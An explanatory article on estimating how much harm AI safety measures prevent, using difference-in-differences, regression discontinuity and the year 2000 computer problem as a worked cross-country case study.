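# Crediting AI safety measures by comparing developers and countries

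## How a measure can be credited with a harm that did not happen

Crediting a safety measure means estimating how much it reduced harm. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems adopt many safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous requests, tests before release, and limits on who may use a model. When little harm follows, the measure may have prevented it, or there may have been little danger to begin with. One company's record alone seldom shows which explanation is right. Researchers in medicine and economics have long had the same problem, and they usually address it by comparing those who adopted a measure with those who did not, or who adopted it later.

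The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Suppose a disaster has a chance p of happening in some period if nobody acts, and a measure removes a share e of that chance. The chance of no disaster is then 1 − p(1 − e). If p is 60 percent and e is 95 percent, the chance of no disaster is 97 percent. If there was no danger, it is 100 percent. These figures are so close that the absence of a disaster is almost no help in telling whether the measure worked or the alarm was false. It is evidence against a third possibility, that the danger was real and the measure useless, because the chance of no disaster would then have been only 40 percent.

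People often conclude from small damage that the danger was small, when in fact preparation kept the damage small. This is called the preparedness paradox. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took the lack of public talk about the ozone hole and acid rain as a sign that neither had ever been worth worrying about, although action had greatly reduced both. Some later accounts of the year 2000 computer problem call the repairs an overreaction on similar grounds. The mistake can create new danger. People who live behind a levee may come to think the land is free of floods, and build on it. The phrase dates from at least 1949, when General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional hearing for a different problem, the ruinous expense of an army the country needed.

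The forum essay *trust is gone ai safety needs individuals* applies the paradox to AI and treats it as almost always a failure of communication. This explanation fits cases where experts know what the preparations achieved and the public does not, but experts often do not know what AI safeguards have achieved. The main international indices of AI governance count laws and published strategies and do not measure whether harm fell.

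The opposite mistake is to credit a precaution with preventing a harm when the danger never existed. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) compares current warnings about AI, including a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, with a century of forecasts of doom that did not come true. One is the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving towards nuclear war. The list is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. Governments pursued deterrence and arms control throughout the Cold War, so nuclear war may not have happened because those precautions worked or because the danger was never real. And even if a forecast of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is exactly right, there is a 90 percent chance that the decade will pass without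 it.

### The basic terms

A safeguard is any technical or organisational practice meant to prevent harm from an AI system. A developer is the company or laboratory that builds the system and decides on its safeguards. The other terms come from the study of cause and effect in medicine and the social sciences, and the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The part of a fall in harm that would not have happened without the measure | Harmful answers fall by 50 a month after a filter arrives; a newer model would have removed 30 of them anyway, so the filter's credit is 20 |
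| Counterfactual | What would have happened to the same developer or country without the measure | The number of harmful answers a chatbot would have given last month with its filter off |
| Comparison group | Those who did not adopt the measure, or adopted it later, and whose record helps to estimate the counterfactual | Chatbots whose developers shipped no filter that year |
| Natural experiment | A situation in which events outside the researcher's control give a measure to some and not to others | A software fault delays a safety update for half of a service's users |
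| Confounder | Something that affects both who adopts a measure and how much harm occurs | A new security chief buys the filter and closes several other holes in the same month |
| Selection | Adoption that depends on the risk faced, so that adopters differ from non-adopters from the start | The developer of the most misused image generator is the first to install a filter |
| Spillover | An effect of one party's measure on parties that did not adopt it | People whom one service turns away take their requests to a rival |
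| Detection effort | How hard a party looks for harms, which changes how many it records | A developer doubles its reviewers and records more incidents, though no more occur |
| Exposure | The amount of use over which harms are counted | Twenty incidents in one million conversations is a worse record than thirty in ten million |

Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without a safety measure, so each method of estimating the measure's credit substitutes an observable number. The methods differ in which number they use and in what must be true for the substitution to be valid.

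### Before and after

The simplest substitute is the adopter's own past. A researcher compares the rate of harm before and after the measure and credits the measure with the difference. This works if nothing else that affects the harm changed in between.

In a classic early case, the London doctor John Snow argued in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856) that sewage in drinking water spread cholera, at a time when many doctors doubted it. Part of his evidence came from towns such as Exeter and Hull, which had changed their water supply between the epidemics of 1832 and 1849. Cholera almost vanished in towns where clean water had replaced polluted water, but the second epidemic was terrible in towns where sewage had got into a previously clean supply. The two results are more persuasive together than either is alone, because if the 1849 epidemic had just been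 milder everywhere, both kinds of town should have improved.

Few AI safeguards come with such a pair. In a single quarter, a developer may release a new model, gain millions of users and hire more reviewers, while the people who try to misuse the system learn new methods. A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of all these changes in its estimate of the safeguard's effect. It is most credible when harm had been steady for a long time and dropped abruptly on the day the measure began.

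### Difference-in-differences

Snow had a better comparison in South London, where two companies piped in water from the Thames. Between the epidemics of 1849 and 1853, the Lambeth Company moved its intake from the middle of the city to Thames Ditton, out of reach of London's sewage. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept drawing water at Battersea. Between 1849 and 1854, cholera deaths fell by 653 per 100,000 people for Lambeth and rose by 118 per 100,000 for Southwark and Vauxhall, according to the teaching notes *Difference in differences (DiD)*, which take the figures from Caniglia and Murray (2020).

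A before-and-after comparison would credit the new intake with preventing 653 deaths per 100,000. But where the water had not changed, the later epidemic killed 118 more people per 100,000 than the earlier one. If Lambeth's customers would otherwise have seen the same rise, the intake should be credited with preventing 653 + 118, or 771, deaths per 100,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. Coleman writes in *John Snow, Cholera, and South London Reconsidered* that Snow is commonly considered the first to have used it. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular of the designs that imitate an experiment without random assignment.

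For a measure that aims to reduce harm, the calculation is

credit = (adopters before − adopters after) − (non-adopters before − non-adopters after).

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions that justify this subtraction. Write Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) for the rates of harm that a party would have in the first and second periods without the measure. The central assumption, parallel trends, is that the average change Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) is the same for adopters and non-adopters. Nobody can observe Y₂(0) for adopters, but under parallel trends a researcher can estimate it by adding the non-adopters' change to the adopters' starting rate. The measure's credit is this estimate minus the adopters' actual rate in the second period.

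Parallel trends can hold even when the developers that adopt a measure differ systematically from those that don't. Roth and colleagues describe a simple model in which it holds, where each party's harm is the sum of a fixed amount of its own, an amount common to everybody in the period, and noise unrelated to adoption. If a developer buys a filter because its product has always been riskier, the comparison is still valid, because the extra risk is present in both periods and cancels. But if it buys the filter because incidents have just shot up, the comparison is biased, since a sudden spike often subsides by itself and the filter would get credit for the fall.

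Confounders that change over time cause the same problem. Roth and colleagues' running example is Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which only some states expanded. The states that expanded it leaned Democratic, and economic changes in the years that followed may have affected them differently from the other states. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that adopts a safeguard around the same time as it moves from hobbyist users to business customers.

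The method also assumes that the measure has no effect before it starts. If a developer tightens its rules in the months before a law takes effect, its "before" rate is already low, and the law gets too little credit.

The comparison also assumes that one party's measure does not affect the others, and spillover breaks this assumption. Bailey and Goodman-Bacon compared American counties that received federal community health centres between 1965 and 1974 with all other counties, and found 15 to 30 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents, against a baseline of 929. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) considers the possibility that the centres also lowered deaths in neighbouring counties. If so, the comparison group improved too, and the estimate is too close to zero. A developer that publishes the attacks its filter catches, so that rivals can block them as well,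 would lose credit in the same way. Spillover can also make the estimate too large. If users turned away by one service do their damage on another, the second service's rate rises, and the subtraction credits the first with preventing harm that it only moved.

Snow could relax some of these assumptions because he had found a natural experiment. Years of competition had left both companies' pipes running down the same streets in much of the area, so neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. Some 300,000 people, rich and poor, fell into two groups that differed, as far as Snow could see, only in their water. He went door to door to establish who had supplied each house where somebody had died, asking for receipts and testing the water for salt. Southwark and Vauxhall's tidal water from Battersea contained nearly forty grains a gallon, and Lambeth's contained less than one. Over the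 whole epidemic of 1854, he calculated 160 deaths per 10,000 people among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 27 among Lambeth's. When two groups are this alike, a direct comparison of their rates depends much less on an assumption about trends.

Such a comparison still needs good records. When the General Board of Health repeated the inquiry by matching lists of deaths to the companies' lists of houses, without visiting anybody, the contrast shrank to 125 against 37. Snow blamed wrong addresses, since many houses had no number or had recently changed it, and poor families often gave the registrar a wrong one. Deaths were about six times as common in houses with the dirty supply, so most mistakes moved a death from Southwark and Vauxhall's count to Lambeth's. Snow also lacked data on exposure. For some time he knew how many people had died in each small district but not how many houses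 each company supplied there, so he could not calculate local death rates.

Later researchers have varied the design. Some study measures that sites adopt on different dates, and others compare the adopter with a weighted average of several non-adopters, called a synthetic control.

### Two developers and a filter

An invented example with small numbers shows how much the result depends on the assumption. Developer A adds a filter to its chatbot, while Developer B, which runs a similar service, does not. Both count incidents per million uses, which adjusts for differences in usage, and both put the same effort into finding incidents throughout.

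| | Before | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (filter) | 40 | 20 | −20 | −50% |
| Developer B (no filter) | 30 | 24 | −6 | −20% |

The filter gets credit for preventing 20 incidents per million in a before-and-after comparison. It would get credit for only 4 if we compared A with B in the second period alone (20 against 24), because that ignores the fact that A started with a higher rate than B.

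Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers. B's rate fell by 6 without a filter, perhaps because both developers had moved to better underlying models. If A's rate would also have fallen by 6 without a filter, it would have reached 34. It reached 20, so the filter gets credit for the further drop of 14.

We could instead assume that A's rate would have fallen by the same percentage as B's. B's rate fell by a fifth, so A's would have gone from 40 to 32, and the credit is 12. An economist would get this answer by doing the same subtraction on the logarithms of the rates, because equal percentage changes are equal differences between logarithms.

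| Assumption about A without the filter | A's counterfactual rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 20 |
| Same fall as B in incidents per million | 34 | 14 |
| Same fall as B in percent | 32 | 12 |

The last two rows both assume parallel trends, but on different scales, and the four observed rates do not favour either scale. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds on every scale only when adoption is as good as random, when the distribution of outcomes without the measure would have stayed the same over time in each group, or when the population is a mixture of those two cases. The two methods would agree here if developers A and B had started from the same rate, or if B's rate had not changed.

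The disagreement here is modest, 14 against 12, but it grows as the starting rates move apart. If B had begun at 4 incidents per million and fallen to 2, subtraction would give A a counterfactual of 38 and the filter a credit of 18. Equal percentages would give A a counterfactual of 20, the rate it reached, and the filter would get no credit.

A scale can sometimes be ruled out because it implies an impossible result. If A had started at 5 incidents per million while B fell from 30 to 24, subtracting B's drop of 6 would give A a counterfactual of minus 1. Roth and Sant'Anna built a formal test on this idea and applied it to American minimum wages between 2007 and 2015. If parallel trends had held on every scale, the states that raised their minimum wage would have had, without the increase, a negative number of workers earning between about 5 and 7 dollars an hour. The test therefore rejected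 the hypothesis that the choice of scale did not matter. It found no such contradiction for 2010 to 2015, but that does not show that any scale would do.

Past trends are limited evidence for choosing a scale. A and B may have moved in parallel on one scale for years and still have diverged in the year of the filter for an unrelated reason. Roth and Sant'Anna recommend using knowledge of the case to justify the choice of scale, unless adoption was close to random or the researcher is willing to assume more about the whole spread of outcomes. For the chatbots, this means asking why B improved. Equal falls in incidents are plausible if a website shut down that had sent every service the same number of attackers per million uses. Equal percentage falls make more sense if new training methods made every model refuse the same share of the requests it used to answer wrongly. If nobody knows why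 B improved, the credit should be reported as a range of 12 to 14, which still doesn't account for chance or other possible differences between A and B.

### Either side of a legal threshold

Some measures apply by rule to everyone above a cutoff. In a regression discontinuity design, statisticians compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes three ingredients of the design: a score, a cutoff, and a rule that assigns the measure to those whose score passes the cutoff.

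One example is Head Start, an American programme of services for poor families with young children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start money. It chose them by their 1960 poverty rate, which put the cutoff at about 59.2 percent. Ludwig and Miller compared child mortality in counties just above the cutoff with child mortality in counties just below it. A county with a poverty rate of 59.3 percent should closely resemble one with a rate of 59.1 percent, except that the first got help with its application.

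The researcher plots harm against the score, estimates the rate of harm as the score approaches the cutoff from each side, and treats the jump between the two estimates as the measure's effect. This assumes that without the measure, harm would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. The result applies only near the cutoff, so Ludwig and Miller's comparison gives no direct estimate for the very poorest counties, where help may have had a larger or smaller effect. Cattaneo and Titiunik consider the most important threat to be that the parties can adjust their own scores precisely enough to choose their side. Parties that take the trouble to stay below a cutoff probably differ from those that don't.

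The European Union's AI Act draws a line of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out. In principle, a researcher could compare harms from models just above and just below the line.

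The reporting duty alone could ruin the comparison. It begins at the same threshold as the duty to reduce risk, so recorded incidents may jump there even if actual harm drops, which would make a useful law look harmful. The comparison also needs many cases near the threshold, but the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as an emerging standard, is meant to rise over time so that it catches only a small number of the most advanced systems.

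Developers can also choose which side of a limit on training computation they fall on. *Beyond Training* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2026) identifies four ways to reach the most advanced capabilities while staying under such a limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model it already has, or use more computation when the model answers questions. Regulators also rely mostly on developers' own figures for computation.

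*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses thresholds based on revenue or number of employees. More companies might be close to a threshold of this kind, but a company that wants to avoid the rule can stop hiring just below the employee limit.

### Was it real, did it work, was it worth it

Disputes about why a harm did not happen often confuse three questions that need separate evidence: whether the danger was real, whether the measure reduced it, and whether the last unit of effort was worthwhile.

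A danger is real if there was a serious chance of harm, even if no harm occurred. A house may have faulty wiring even if it never burns down. In the invented case, B's 24 incidents per million are good evidence that chatbots without the filter do harm, but not that the filter works, because a measure can target the wrong part of a real danger. The estimate of 12 to 14 incidents is evidence about whether the filter works.

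Neither figure shows whether A spent the right amount. Suppose A's chatbot has 50 million uses a year, so that a credit of 14 per million comes to 700 incidents, and A spent 2 million dollars on safety. The first million paid for a basic filter that prevented 650 incidents, and the second paid for a stricter setting that prevented another 50. A spent about 2,900 dollars per prevented incident on average, but 20,000 dollars for each of the last 50. That may be worth spending to prevent instructions for weapons but not to prevent rude replies. The assessment should also count the legitimate requests that the stricter setting refused.

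Someone who calls a precaution an overreaction is, properly speaking, answering this last question. The danger may still have been real, and the measure may have worked. But comparing A with B cannot support the charge either, because it measures the effect of the whole filter at once. To learn what the second million achieved, a researcher would need developers that stopped at the basic version.

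## The year 2000 computer problem: countries that spent much and countries that spent little

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved it by storing years as two digits, a habit that lasted long after memory became cheap. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, gives the example of a program that calculates ages. For someone born in 1950, it subtracts 50 from 99 in 1999 and gets 49, but in 2000 it subtracts 50 from 00 and gets minus 50. A program with this kind of error might keep running, store the wrong number and corrupt its records, or stop, and it was nearly impossible to predict which.

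People called this fault Y2K, or the millennium bug. It also affected embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, medical devices and the control equipment of power stations. Engineers could rewrite every date with a four-digit year, which was the most thorough remedy but costly. A cheaper remedy was to make programs read the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and the rest as 1920 to 1999, but this would fail for dates after 2019. Engineers could also replace the system, or set its clock back to an earlier year to postpone the problem.

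The United States spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 problem, including $8.5 billion within the federal government, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The national total comes from the Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, which put spending at roughly $30 billion a year since 1997. Estimates of worldwide spending are rougher. The committee took its figure of $500 billion from a Newsweek journalist, and the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated $320 billion.

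Little happened when the date changed. The committee knew of hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of one film. The Pentagon could not process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because somebody had botched a Y2K repair. Later in January the managers of national and corporate Y2K programmes met to compare notes, and none of them had expected fewer failures than occurred. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that they classed 80 percent of the failures as insignificant, 16 percent as brief interruptions to a service, and 4 percent as significant interruptions.

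### The argument from Italy and Russia

Countries that had seemed unprepared had no more trouble than the others when the year 2000 began. In November 1999 the State Department had issued a travel advisory covering Russia and Ukraine, and a British business group had told travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. When none of the three suffered a breakdown, many people concluded that the heavy spenders had paid to guard against a threat that did not exist.

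The Australian economist John Quiggin, one of the few commentators to doubt the danger in print beforehand, made this case most fully in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but concludes that most of the money was wasted. He compares countries that spent heavily with countries that spent little and, because both came through about equally well, gives the extra spending almost no credit. The argument works only if Italy and Russia did little, they were about as vulnerable as the heavy spenders, nobody else protected them, and people would have noticed computer failures there.

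The comparison depends heavily on these premises because it covers only one period. Computers had never been through a change of century before, so researchers cannot use difference-in-differences, which would subtract each country's earlier record to remove lasting differences between countries.

### What the two countries did

Italy started late. Umpleby writes that its government appointed a Y2K coordinator only in late 1998 and left him without an office, staff or budget for several months. The head of the official Y2K body estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was.

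Critics of the spending exaggerated how little Italy had done. They quoted a total of £1.6 million, but *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reported that this covered only the running costs of the coordination office, not what ministries and companies had spent on repairs. IDC estimated Italian spending at $2.5 billion in 1999 alone. To compare countries of different sizes, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, because it had no count of computers. Thomas quotes the results for 1999 as about $195 a line in the United States and $97, or about half as much, in Italy. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, since Americans had been spending heavily for longer.

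Goodwin found that Russia did spend far less. Its organisations worked around the fault by hand or moved their clocks back. A clock rollback costs almost nothing and works as a safeguard for a time, but a comparison of budgets misses it. The Senate committee reported that most fixes outside the United States were temporary rollbacks. Other countries also spent very little. On the Cooperation Center's index of 50 countries, Sweden ranked highest at $318 a line and Bulgaria lowest at $2.

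### How vulnerable they were

American officials attributed part of the calm abroad to a lack of computers. John Koskinen, who chaired the president's Y2K council, told the Office of International Information Programs (2000) that developing countries depended less on digital technology. In 1997 India had 19 telephones per 1,000 people, compared with 679 in Sweden. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre conceded that Pentagon analysts may have projected American business practices onto the rest of the world, according to the news story *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* (2000).

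Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. Figures from Iammarino support him. Italy's spending on information technology and telecommunications reached 5.0 percent of its national income in 1999, and the country made up 11 percent of the Western European market, compared with 15 percent for France and 18 percent for the United Kingdom. Quiggin adds that the least advanced of the countries with many computers should have fared worst, because they relied most on old machines and on programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

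In Russia, the automatic controls of fossil-fuel power plants had Y2K faults, but Umpleby writes that staff could and did run the plants by hand. Vulnerable computers are less dangerous for an organisation that can manage without them for a few days.

So Italy was vulnerable but did more than it seemed to, while Russia did little but could fall back on manual control. The sceptics need an example of a country that was vulnerable and did little, and South Korea may be a better candidate. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds on repairs, while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic used similar equipment and did nothing. He thought they could not both be right. After the date change, about 900 Korean families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear for trial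 in January 1900, but the country had no disaster. But Anderson was describing what his contacts told him before 2000, and Korean firms may have caught up in the last months before the date change.

### Repairs made by others

When Italy's coordinator finally asked the key utilities about their preparations, they told him that the problem had already been fixed. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had probably been working with the utilities because their own Italian operations needed power and telephones. Apparently nobody had told the government. Motorola paid for overtime support to keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over the new year, and helped its Asian suppliers to find faults.

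This explanation predates the result, so defenders of the spending did not make it up afterwards to save their case. In the autumn of 1999, American embassies asked multinationals about local utilities and learned that the utilities were in good shape. By November the American government expected few serious disruptions abroad, and it decided against sending large stocks of emergency supplies.

Russia and Ukraine also had help from American and European organisations, which worked with local engineers to repair essential equipment. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that rich countries gave developing and emerging economies more than $100 million for Y2K projects, and that the World Bank lent another $169 million.

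Early starters also made repairs cheaper for everybody else. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Repairing a million lines would have cost a company $1 million to $2 million in 1996, but a late starter paying three cents a line would have spent $30,000. A country could therefore spend a small fraction of what another spent and still be almost as well protected.

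Knowledge spread in the same way. At first nobody knew which devices in a power plant or telephone exchange contained a dangerous date, so early starters checked all of them. They found serious risks in only a few kinds of equipment and published their findings, so late starters could go straight to that equipment. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a fix from one of them could protect customers in many countries. Similarly, The Conversation argues that commercial software patches released worldwide protected people who had prepared nothing themselves.

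American law encouraged this exchange. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited the liability of companies that disclosed Y2K information in good faith. It also eased their fear that sharing information within an industry would break antitrust law. The Food and Drug Administration listed medical devices on its website, with links to what manufacturers said about each. In Britain, the Medical Devices Agency called a general clearing house irresponsible because the agency could not verify manufacturers' claims. Anderson complained that hospitals wrote separately to the same suppliers and got the same evasive letters.

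All this is spillover, and it can badly distort a comparison. In an invented example, two countries each have 1,000 important systems that would fail if nobody anywhere made repairs. One country spends heavily and the other lightly, and the heavy spender's companies repair many of the light spender's systems as well as their own country's.

| | Heavy spender | Light spender |
|---|---|---|
| Failures if nobody makes repairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
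| Failures prevented by the country's own work | 950 | 240 |
| Failures prevented by the heavy spender's companies abroad | none | 700 |
| Failures that people see | 50 | 60 |

The heavy spender's programme prevented 950 failures at home and 700 abroad, but somebody who looks only at the last row will credit it with preventing 10. Some of the light spender's own 240 repairs may also have depended on tools from the heavy spender. The visible difference is 950 − 700 − 240 = 10. It is close to zero if the repairs had no effect anywhere, as the sceptics believe, but also if repairs by others and cheap late repairs together protect the light spender about as well as the heavy spender's own programme protects it.

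A researcher could tell these possibilities apart by looking at places that outside help was unlikely to reach. The Senate committee listed several faults in such places in Italy. Automated systems failed at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, and 20 small town governments had various problems. This fits the idea that foreign companies helped the utilities but not local government. But the list also includes signalling and billing faults at Telecom Italia, and the committee had not verified the incidents or confirmed that Y2K caused them.

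### Failures that nobody recorded

Official reports suggested that the date change caused very few failures. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000) records a conference call between national coordinators on 4 January 2000. By then 142 countries had sent in status reports, and the chairman mentioned only two outages, one of them at an aluminium facility in Venezuela where a temperature gauge had failed.

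These reports were badly incomplete. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. The 32 included Britain, Canada and Australia, which had all prepared thoroughly, so countries that spent little were not the only ones that underreported. Countries and companies had nothing to gain by publicising a fault that they could quietly fix. Surveys before the date change had found that more than 70 percent of companies had had Y2K faults, nearly all without the public knowing.

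Countries also differed in how hard they looked for faults. The committee's own list has 24 entries for Japan and 6 for Italy, but Japan did not necessarily have four times as many faults. Accounts disagree even about nuclear power stations. Goodwin writes that safety systems failed at ten of them worldwide. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee describes the trouble at seven plants as minor glitches in systems unrelated to safety.

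Some harm came to light only much later. In January 2000, a computer used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was found when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

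But nobody could have overlooked a national blackout or the collapse of a banking system. The fourth premise therefore holds for disasters, and the sceptics can fairly say that Italy and Russia had none. The records are too poor to show whether countries that spent little had more of the smaller failures.

### The case for fixing on failure

Quiggin thought most organisations should have waited to see what broke and then repaired it, which people in the business call fixing on failure. He made exceptions for a few critical systems.

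Quiggin's best evidence comes from small firms. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and surveys suggested that many were not ready. Few reported trouble afterwards. The president's Y2K council suggested that firms tended not to report problems they had fixed quickly, and noted that most earlier faults had inconvenienced nobody. To Quiggin, the obvious implication was that small firms had fixed faults as they appeared and come to little harm. This comparison is more convincing than the one with Italy, because large and small American firms shared an economy and a power supply. It still doesn't show what would have happened without large firms' preparations, because a shop that did nothing could rely on the work of its bank, its telephone company and perhaps its software supplier.

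Sceptics also pointed to the record for 1999. Some failures were expected that year because many programs work with future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year before January. The consultancy Gartner, which had done much to raise the alarm, estimated that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and the other 55 percent later in 2000. In December 1999, British card terminals rejected valid cards because they processed payments four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. But no critical system failed that year. Quiggin reasoned that if about twice as many failures were still to come, the best forecast for critical failures was twice the 1999 total, which was still zero, even if everybody stopped making repairs.

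The strength of this evidence depends on how many critical failures one had feared. Suppose each had an independent 35 percent chance of happening in 1999. If three were coming, the chance of seeing none that year would be 0.65³, or about 27 percent. For seven it would be 5 percent, and for fifty practically zero. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence against general collapse, but much weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures.

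The evidence also applied better to accounting software than to machinery. An accounting program may have to handle dates in 2000 months early, whereas a controller in a power station may not have to until midnight on 31 December. A Gartner chart that the Senate committee reproduced shows failures in embedded systems spiking at the date change for this reason. Companies were also repairing systems throughout the 1990s, often starting with those that would fail first, which would have reduced the number of failures in 1999.

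Quiggin questioned the claim that Italy had relied on other countries' work. If copying was enough, he argued, Australia could have copied too and saved much of the A$12 billion it is thought to have spent. He also found copying hard to reconcile with the official account, in which people had to check vast numbers of devices one by one.

The second point has a good reply, which is that checking every device did look necessary at the start, and people learned otherwise by checking many of them. The first point is harder to answer. Some countries had to start early, or there would have been no cheap tools for the others to wait for. The International Y2K Cooperation Center argues that the early starters were those who depended most on technology and faced the greatest risk from waiting. But this doesn't mean that every rich country had to start early. Some could probably have delayed work on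 less important systems and paid far less for it, at the risk that the tools would arrive too late.

Quiggin argues that so many organisations overspent because their managers had lopsided incentives. A manager who proposed waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, for any failure, whereas one who repaired everything could always say that the repairs had worked. He thought this pressure was strongest in English-speaking countries, where people sue for negligence more readily. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Sweden, which spent the most per telephone line, is not an English-speaking country and has a different legal tradition. Bad incentives also do not show that a particular repair was useless.

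### What tests showed before midnight

Anybody could find out what a single machine would do without repairs by setting its clock forward. In 1997 Chrysler shut a car assembly plant near Detroit and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anybody in or out, and the time clocks needed for paying staff did not work. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, and its computers failed to recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Such tests are much better evidence that the fault was real than Italy's experience.

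They do not show how much damage a fault would have caused once people reacted to it, and on that question the evidence from before 2000 is more favourable to the sceptics. Anderson, a computer security researcher, helped Cambridge University survey its systems. The university was a good place to look because it had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work included treating patients, running particle accelerators and providing hotel-like accommodation. In July 1998 he had estimated a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, and only a 20 percent chance that the bug would do no measurable damage to the economy.

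The survey results made Anderson much calmer. The university replaced some systems and patched others, but found no bug that would have seriously disrupted its work if left alone until January 2000. Somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour if an electronic door failed, and a department could write its few hundred cheques a month by hand if the accounting system failed. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that small business owners who did nothing were probably acting rationally.

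His finding also relies on spillover. Manufacturers had supplied patches for all the affected major equipment, such as medical scanners, and Anderson set these systems aside when he asked what would have happened without the university's own effort. He was more worried about big companies, since a bank, for example, cannot process millions of transactions by hand. In 1986 he had worked at a bank whose new accounting software would have failed as the date approached, first for 180-day deposits and eventually for ordinary current accounts. The bank later spent a fortune repairing it.

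Fears about embedded chips turned out to be greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, according to the Senate committee. A British government report estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. If each had a single chip, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to 70,000. Not all of these would have interrupted a service, since a "failure" often meant that a machine displayed or recorded the wrong date and kept working.

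A low failure rate can still matter to a company. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Of those, about three (4 percent) had date faults. Kraft considered every controller critical, because it would have to destroy any food that it could not be sure was properly cooked.

### Danger, total effort and the last dollar

Comparing countries gives the least evidence about whether the danger was real. Setting computer clocks forward showed that it was real for business software, though the danger from chips was thousands of times smaller than experts had believed. The comparison does rule out one version of the danger, in which any country that started late would collapse however much help it had, because the night passed quietly in Italy and Russia.

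The comparison gives no usable figure for the effect of the repair effort as a whole, because nobody had a comparison group that the repairs did not reach. Italy's experience does not show what would have happened if Microsoft, Motorola, Shell and the makers of industrial controls had all done nothing. Bob Hammersley, a senior manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, told Goodwin that his business would literally have stopped without the repairs. He may well have been right about the tills, but he was defending his own department's spending.

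The sceptics are more persuasive about the last part of the spending. Late, cheap preparation worked about as well as early, expensive preparation, at least at preventing large failures. This result, the experience of small firms and the findings from Cambridge together suggest that heavy spenders gained little from the money they spent checking minor systems. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls officials checking whether microwave ovens were ready for the new century.

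Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion this amounts to. Part of it went to equipment that companies would have needed soon anyway, so it was not really an expense of the repairs. Organisations also gained newer machines and, often for the first time, a full list of the computers they owned.

The Senate committee judged that the whole effort had been justified, based on testimony from 1998 and early 1999, when experts still expected 2 to 3 percent of chips to fail. That testimony is a fair basis for judging the decision at the time, but it cannot show that the money was well spent in hindsight. The committee was also judging a campaign it had promoted through 35 hearings and hundreds of letters.

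A proper evaluation might have narrowed the dispute. Umpleby urged social scientists to study Y2K as a large-scale social experiment, since it threatened every society at the same moment. They could have compared cases with much more in common than Italy and the United States. In 1998 Anderson noted that his local water company was spending some £30 million on the bug, while a similar company in the north of England was spending about one percent of that. An investigator could have examined both companies' fault logs, asked what each had repaired, and set the clocks forward on copies of the systems that the second company had left alone.

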